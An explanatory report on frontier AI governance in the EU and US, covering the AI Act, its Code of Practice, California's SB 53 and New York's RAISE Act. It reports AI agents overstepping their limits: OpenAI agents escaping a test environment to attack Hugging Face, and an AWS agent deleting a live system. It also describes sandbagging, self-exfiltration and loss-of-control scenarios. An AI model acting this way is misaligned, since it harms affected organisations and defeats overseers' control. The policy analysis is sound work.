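# How the European Union, the United States and China govern frontier AI, self-improving systems and rogue agents

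## The basic terms and the kinds of rule a government can make

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, official standards and voluntary commitments that governments use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. In the United States, a few states have passed laws, while the federal government has mostly used presidential orders, testing arrangements and agreements with companies. China has binding rules for public AI services and non-binding national guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, on the wider risks.

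Much of this law was written before two developments of 2026. AI systems now do a large and growing part of the research that produces new AI systems, and AI agents have broken into the computers of real organisations without anyone telling them to. Lawmakers, companies and researchers do not always use the terms for these developments in the same way.

### Models, agents and control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the level of the most capable that exist. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 18 November 2026, is an example. A model that led the field two years ago is ordinary now, but legislators need a fixed criterion, so they often use the amount of computation that went into training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is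 one arithmetic operation). The number above which a rule applies is called a compute threshold, and each law sets its own.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, opening files or sending messages. It works through a task step by step, looking at the result of each step before choosing the next. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can take the description of a fault in a program, find the faulty lines, change them and run the tests. The damage an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions as well as the model's ability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that companies and officials should start with those permissions, because the science of measuring a model's abilities and tendencies is still too immature to support a system of rules.

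Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its busiest internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A rule that applies only when a company puts a model on the market does not cover this use. But companies treat internal deployment as risky in itself. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*.

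A rogue agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world which its developer or user did not authorise. It need not be malicious. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do well on the test. Other cases are harder to classify. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, which had a routine bug to fix in December 2025. According to the paper, the agent decided that the quickest way was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours. The paper adds that the system was "working as designed". The agent evidently had the access it needed, but nobody had asked it to use that access in this way. A law has to define whether such an act counts as unauthorised.

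Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. If developers switch off a rogue agent within the hour, they have had an incident but have not lost control. Bollinger and colleagues use the example of an agent that escapes the place where it was running and gathers resources on its own. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, they judged that no current system had fully shown the abilities needed to do this, though the gap was closing fast. They also describe a slower way to lose control, in which no agent escapes. As agents prove useful, the people in charge read their output less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give away.

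Lawmakers began using the term "loss of control" before anyone had agreed on its meaning. Apollo Research found it in a California statute, in the EU's code for general-purpose models and in a bill before the US Senate. Some definitions in the literature cover faults that happen today, and others cover only the acts of a future superintelligence. Apollo Research drew twelve concrete scenarios from 130 works and sorted them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). This gave three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national event, presumably including an outage like Amazon's. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The scheme seems to have no clear place for a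 world in which people survive but never regain control, which is odd because many who worry about loss of control worry about exactly that outcome.

### Self-improvement as a scale

Self-improving AI is easier to follow as a scale than as something that begins on a particular day. The scale runs from a person who asks for help with a line of code to a model that makes the next model. The research institute Epoch AI has a formal version, with levels from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026), also from Epoch, proposes a way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the US government's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation.

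At the low end, a researcher uses AI as a coding aid, asking a chatbot for a short piece of code, copying it into an editor and doing the rest alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says staff at the company worked this way from 2023 to 2025. Agents that write and edit whole files came later.

At a higher level of automation, a researcher decides what to test, and an AI agent writes the code, starts the training run and monitors it. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, of 18 November, gives agents working on their own a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, but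 only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

The next stage, AL4 on Epoch's scale, is AI that leads projects under supervision. A person gives a general instruction, the AI does most of the work, and the person checks it. At this stage, some of the ideas may start to come from the AI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) recounts what OpenAI's staff told the company about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers in charge of pre-training (the first and largest phase of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, and one of them credited Codex with key insights. Staff who worked on the later phase of training and on safety monitoring still traced every idea they named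 to a person.

At AL5, the highest level on Epoch's scale, an AI system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involved. A system that does this for an entire new model builds its successor alone. If each model is also better at AI research than the one before, each generation can speed up the next. This is recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part.

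Companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which by that definition began some time ago. Two executives may therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under way while agreeing on every fact. The choice of definition matters once the phrase enters a bill, and legislators have not yet settled on one.

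The worry about the far end of the scale is loss of control. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's account of how this might happen. Today's models occasionally pursue aims that their makers did not intend. If each model makes the next, these faults could become more common and harder to explain with each generation, until people can no longer control the models.

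In late 2026 the leading laboratories placed themselves in the middle of the scale. Anthropic put Claude at the "leads" level in 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at full autonomy in none of it. OpenAI reported in November that agents alone finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that people were still "a core part" of the work. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future".

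These figures come from the companies themselves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complained in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that public knowledge of the matter rests almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its numbers may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. One outside test suggests a lower place on the scale, at least for original ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result covers a single technique, and it is compatible with the companies' figures, since most of what agents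 do at the laboratories is carrying out people's existing ideas.

A higher place on the scale also does not translate directly into faster progress. OpenAI points out that research has many bottlenecks, so the overall pace will probably lag behind such measures. However, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

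### The tools of government

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it names, and whoever breaks it faces fines, court orders or, in some fields, prison. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level. The state's attorney general can sue developers that fail to publish one. The EU's AI Act is also a statute, although the EU calls it a "regulation", its word for a law that applies directly in every member state. In the United States, a federal statute can displace state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption.

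An administrative regulation is a rule that a ministry or agency issues under powers a statute gives it. It binds companies as firmly as the statute does, and the agency usually enforces it. China governs AI largely through such rules. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued measures on generative AI services with other ministries, and the authorities can order a provider that breaks them to suspend its service. Chinese lawyers reserve the term "administrative regulation" for texts of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, and rank the CAC's measures one step lower, but both are binding. An agency can also use an existing power against a single firm. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

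A code of practice spells out how a company can meet a duty that the law states in general terms. The EU's Code of Practice of 2025 does this for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The code applies only to companies that sign it, and a company does not break the law by refusing to sign or by departing from the code. It must then prove by some other means that it meets the Act's duties, and the European Commission can fine it for breaching those duties. Governments like codes partly because they can revise them faster than statutes, which helps in a field where technical rules "quickly fall behind", according to an October 2026 article in The National Law Review.

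Technical standards cover finer details, such as how to label a generated image, how to test a model and what to log. China separates mandatory national standards from recommended ones. Products and services that fail a mandatory standard cannot legally be sold, and since 2025 one such standard has set out how providers must label AI-generated content. Companies may ignore a recommended standard without penalty unless a regulation or contract refers to it and makes it binding. Most American guidance is voluntary. According to The National Law Review, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, advises safely stopping development where a system presents unacceptable risk. A company that continues anyway does not break any rule.

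An executive order is an instruction from the US president that binds federal agencies and their officials, who answer to the president if they disobey. It affects companies indirectly, when an agency changes what it buys, what it licenses or how it applies an existing statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report very large training runs, and it had to rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the authority to do so. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A court can also block an order if the president has exceeded the powers granted by the Constitution or a statute.

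A voluntary accord binds only its signatories, and only by their word. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that it recommends steps close to one Anthropic had already taken, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. A signatory that abandons such an accord damages its reputation and may lose customers. It may also face action under consumer protection law, since the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. Companies can also make promises without any government, and these can be both quick to make and modest. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He argues for a law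 because a single company outside a voluntary scheme could endanger the public, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

### Three measures

Rules as different as a Chinese labelling standard and a Californian statute are hard to compare as they stand. Three measures make it possible.

Legal form is how binding a rule is: who must obey it, who enforces it, and what the penalty is for breaking it. The forms, from most to least binding, are roughly statutes and regulations, then codes and standards that a statute refers to, then plain guidance and promises. But a statute that nobody enforces may have less effect than guidance from an agency that also decides who gets a licence.

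A rule's scope is the models, risks and stages of development it covers. A law may pick out models by a compute threshold, by the developer's size or by whether the public can use them. For risks, the EU uses the term systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause, while American state laws use catastrophic risk, meaning harm above a stated number of casualties or amount of damage. The stages are training, internal deployment and release. The stage may matter most for self-improving AI, because a company can use a model to build the next one without ever releasing it.

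A rule's ambition is how much it requires. The least demanding rules require a developer to disclose its safety framework, test results or accidents. Stricter ones require it to test its models or let someone else test them. The most demanding require that someone be able to stop a training run, a release or an internal use, and specify who decides. More ambitious rules are not necessarily more binding. A statute backed by fines may require only a published document, while a company may promise in an unenforceable accord to halt its own work.

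## The European Union's binding law and code of practice

The AI Act mostly regulates particular uses of AI. It bans some, such as social scoring, and sets strict conditions for others, such as software that sorts job applications, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains. General-purpose models do not fit this design, because one model can serve thousands of uses that its developer never planned. The legislators therefore wrote separate rules, Articles 51 to 56, for "providers", the companies that develop such models and offer them in the EU.

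### Duties for every model, and more for the most powerful

The provider of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give the businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used in training. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), developers who release a model as free, open-source software are exempt from the first two of these duties, and a provider based outside Europe must appoint a representative there. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

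The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its likely effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Only a handful of developers make such models, which are usually identified by training compute above 10^25 FLOP.

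Article 55 gives these developers four extra duties. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, part of an online edition of the Act that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, maintains. A provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
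- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether they arise from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

The provider must also notify the Commission that it has such a model.

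These duties begin well before release. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and expects risk assessment to continue from then on, according to guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The Act's treatment of internal use is less clear. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. But a developer can also place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk.

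### From safety framework to model report

Article 55 fits on a single page and lacks the detail a company would need to plan a testing programme. The practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), one of the Code's three chapters. The other two, on transparency and copyright, cover duties that all providers share. Independent experts, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the chairs, wrote the safety chapter as ten commitments.

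A signatory first writes a safety framework that describes when it will test a model during development, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous, and who in the company is responsible. For each risk that it measures in levels, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review the framework at least once a year.

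During development the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies itself. METR's template, which any developer may copy, suggests a test each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or a new team gets access to it. The full procedure has to take place at least once before release, and it starts with identifying the risks. Every signatory must assess four:

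- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, chiefly that the model makes such weapons easier to build or more destructive;
- loss of control, which the drafters defined much as the previous section does;
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning that the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

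The company must also look for further risks itself. The drafters suggested many possibilities, including concentration of power, environmental damage and threats to democratic processes. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

The company then analyses each risk, mostly by testing the model. The methods range from question sets to trials that measure how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so the testers must push the model at least as hard as a realistic attacker would. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose because it has recognised the test. The drafters thought 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. The company does not need them if the model is no riskier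 than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may give the estimate as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate".

The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable, mostly by criteria it sets itself. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so the company has to keep adding tiers as its models improve. In an earlier version of METR's template, for example, a model enters the cyber tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the company would need security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the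 company would need to check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the matching safeguards may not be sufficient.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests are faulty or safeguards fail. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development, but the specific steps listed concern a model's availability on the market and do not include halting a training run.

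Safeguards come in two kinds. Safety measures act on the model's behaviour and on who can use it. For example, a company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or open access in stages. Security measures keep the model from being copied, leaked or sabotaged. The company must plan for an outside team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and serious attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. It must also plan for insiders, among whom the drafters included an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. It has to plan for a national intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if it expects to be a target. The security commitment does not apply if a more capable model is already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

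Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report describes the model and how it should behave, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's output from each test, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company can release the model without waiting for approval or a reply, so this is a notification system rather than a licensing system. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first. The company normally sends an update every six months for its most capable models.

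The remaining commitments concern the company's organisation and reporting. At least one senior manager who does not also run research or products must support and monitor risk management. The company may not retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about systemic risks. It must report serious incidents within days, with the deadline depending on the harm. It must publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public sees much less than the regulator.

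### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list. Press reports can make it easy to confuse the Code with a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories.

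xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It still owes the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, and has to prove by other means that it meets them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed any part by the end of July 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A year earlier its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

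Under Article 55, the Commission assesses whether a non-signatory's own proof of compliance is adequate. In practice, the Code is probably still the standard. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents several providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". A company such as Meta may organise its testing differently, but it would struggle to explain why it had done none.

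The Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the Code's drafters stated that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Code is an interim measure until European standards bodies finish a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. That standard will give companies a firmer guarantee, because under Article 55 anyone who meets it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

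### The timetable, and what the Omnibus changed

The legislators phased the Act in over several years. For general-purpose models, the duties came a year before the means to enforce them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
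| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to investigate, order corrections and fine |
| Late August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a grace period for older models. This period matters little for frontier AI, because a model from July 2025 will be two years old when it ends, and the developer will have replaced that model long before then.

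The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is an amending law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 after companies and member states complained that the technical standards were not ready. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It does not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists Articles 51 to 56 and the enforcement date of 2 August 2026 as unchanged.

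The amendments do make some limited changes, though. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. An agent such as OpenAI's Codex, which runs on OpenAI's own models, should therefore fall under the AI Office instead of authorities in 27 countries. Exceptions include police, border and financial uses. The Omnibus also gives "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than small businesses, lighter paperwork and a lower ceiling on fines.

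The AI Office began enforcement by asking some of the leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and more than 30 other companies about copyright and their missing summaries of training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler gives 24 August. In November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more on that year's safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

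### The case for one binding law

In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" and that Europe had "anticipated this development" with a "clear, risk-based and durable framework". Her statement, reproduced in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, also argued that the framework gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public. The timing supports her claim that Europe anticipated the risks. In July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Code made loss of control and cyber offence compulsory subjects for its signatories to consider.

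A binding law also applies to companies that would never volunteer. Meta declined to sign the Code but must still meet every obligation in Article 55. The law gives companies that do make promises another reason to keep them. Before enforcement began, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission that "the credibility of the entire regime" depended on the Commission using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

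Their argument assumes that the Commission will act. On 30 July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". The Commission could not yet open a formal investigation on that date, but it could have spoken publicly. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic partly address the complaint. By late November campaigners were urging the EU, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

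### Four objections and the replies

The chapter is expensive to follow. A signatory needs teams of qualified evaluators, outside testers, encrypted storage for its models, staff to write and update the reports, and an archive that it keeps for ten years. The Commission replies that only a small number of companies carry these costs. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Smaller signatories may also file less detailed reports, and a model no riskier than an earlier one needs much less work. This is a good answer for startups but a weaker one for a mid-sized European developer whose model crosses the threshold, since that company has to meet much the same demands as Google with far fewer staff.

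The complaint that the chapter is vague is harder to answer, and it was close to Kaplan's objection. The word "appropriate" occurs throughout, and the drafters defined it as "suitable and necessary" to achieve the purpose. They defined "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a company must exceed best practice without knowing by how much. The Commission's guidelines help somewhat because it will base its enforcement on them, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The drafters argued that AI changes too quickly for fixed wording, and they asked readers to interpret every commitment by its purpose. They have a point, because a test specified in July 2025 would probably be too easy for the models of late 2026, but vague terms also let a company set its tiers generously and call the result acceptable. Only decisions in actual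 cases can settle how much latitude a company has.

The vagueness matters more because some people suspect the companies of having contributed to it. Companies that the Code would bind did help to shape it. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters would draw on comments from an EU survey and from workshops with providers. The Code's signatories now also discuss how to apply it in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Defenders of the process reply that the companies only commented, while independent experts wrote the text, and that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, had to confirm that it was adequate. A weak code would also not weaken the law, because Article 55 applies whatever the Code leaves out. That is correct, but the Commission is unlikely to punish a company for doing exactly what the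 Commission has endorsed. The open letter points to what may be a larger weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter's signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about such things as training compute and test results.

Most frontier models come from American companies, and others come from China. The EU's leverage over these developers is access to its market, because the Act applies to anyone who offers a model there, wherever the company is based. That leverage weakens if a developer doesn't offer a model in the EU or thinks it can do without European customers. The EU also faces political pressure from the United States. Soares recounts that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened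 it with consequences. Virkkunen has acknowledged that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international, and the Commission is seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

Defenders can also argue that European rules may have effects outside Europe. When the Code came out, CSET, the Georgetown research centre, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might shape global expectations of frontier developers. METR's template offers modest evidence for this. The later version is meant to satisfy both the Code and California's SB 53, so a developer in San Francisco could use a largely European checklist to meet its duties under California law.

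## State laws in the United States

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier models come from the states. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the middle of 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that state AI laws generally stay in force despite an executive order of December 2025, unless Congress overrides them. Some state legislators present their laws as a substitute for federal ones. When California enacted a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney in September 2026, his office said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks itself.

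In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a working group to propose a policy for frontier models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He signed its successor, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the country and SB 1047 as a stricter version of it.

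Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. One draft required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires none. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The amendments also let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

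### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it.

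The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. The main ones are how it decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and which safeguards it then applies. The framework must also explain how the company reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. Other matters include the company's use of outside evaluators, its response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight.

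The word "approaches" gives companies wide discretion. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to outside evaluation, but doesn't require it to hire an evaluator. A company that explained why it tests its own models would arguably meet this requirement. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

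The other main document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller frontier developers this is little more than a product label. It gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must add summaries of:

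- the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, and the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- anything else they did to follow the framework for that model.

A company can put all this in its system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Those developers probably had to change little about their releases, but leaving the information out is now a violation. Developers don't need official approval, as under the EU's Code, and they don't even have to send the report to an official. They also don't have to publish it before they give the model to an outside tester, because SB 53 doesn't count that as a release.

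Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

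### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 is concerned only with catastrophic risk, which has a much narrower meaning than the EU's "systemic risk". The developer's work with a frontier model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

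- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some harms regardless of their size. It does not cover harm from information that the public can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes harm from lawful activities of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

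The wording may also exclude some large harms. If criminals used a model for a hundred thousand small frauds that together cost $2 billion, no single incident would reach the damage threshold. If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably not qualify under the second item on the list, however much damage it did, because that item covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The EU's Code would cover such an attack, and its rules on harmful manipulation have no counterpart in California.

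### Protection for employees who report dangers

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the letter in its analysis of SB 1047. SB 53 has a chapter on the same problem.

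The chapter bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true and must make it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The chapter does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

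Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, except those a report accuses. In court, the employee must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

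A "covered employee" is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety testing team qualifies, but an engineer who builds training software and notices something alarming may not. The engineer can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but has the least protection when a model looks dangerous and the company has not broken any rule.

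### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed its own bill in 2025, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, signed it in December. She signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word, and the framework and transparency report it requires cover the same subjects as California's. The wording differs slightly: a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter.

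New York's larger changes are to the state's own role. The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with this office. The statement names the company, its contacts and its main owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Large developers share the cost of running the office, which will publish a list of those that have filed.

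The Act gives the office no power to reject a statement because it considers a model unsafe, so the requirement does not amount to a licence. The office's power to write rules may prove more important, because it can consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can enact them.

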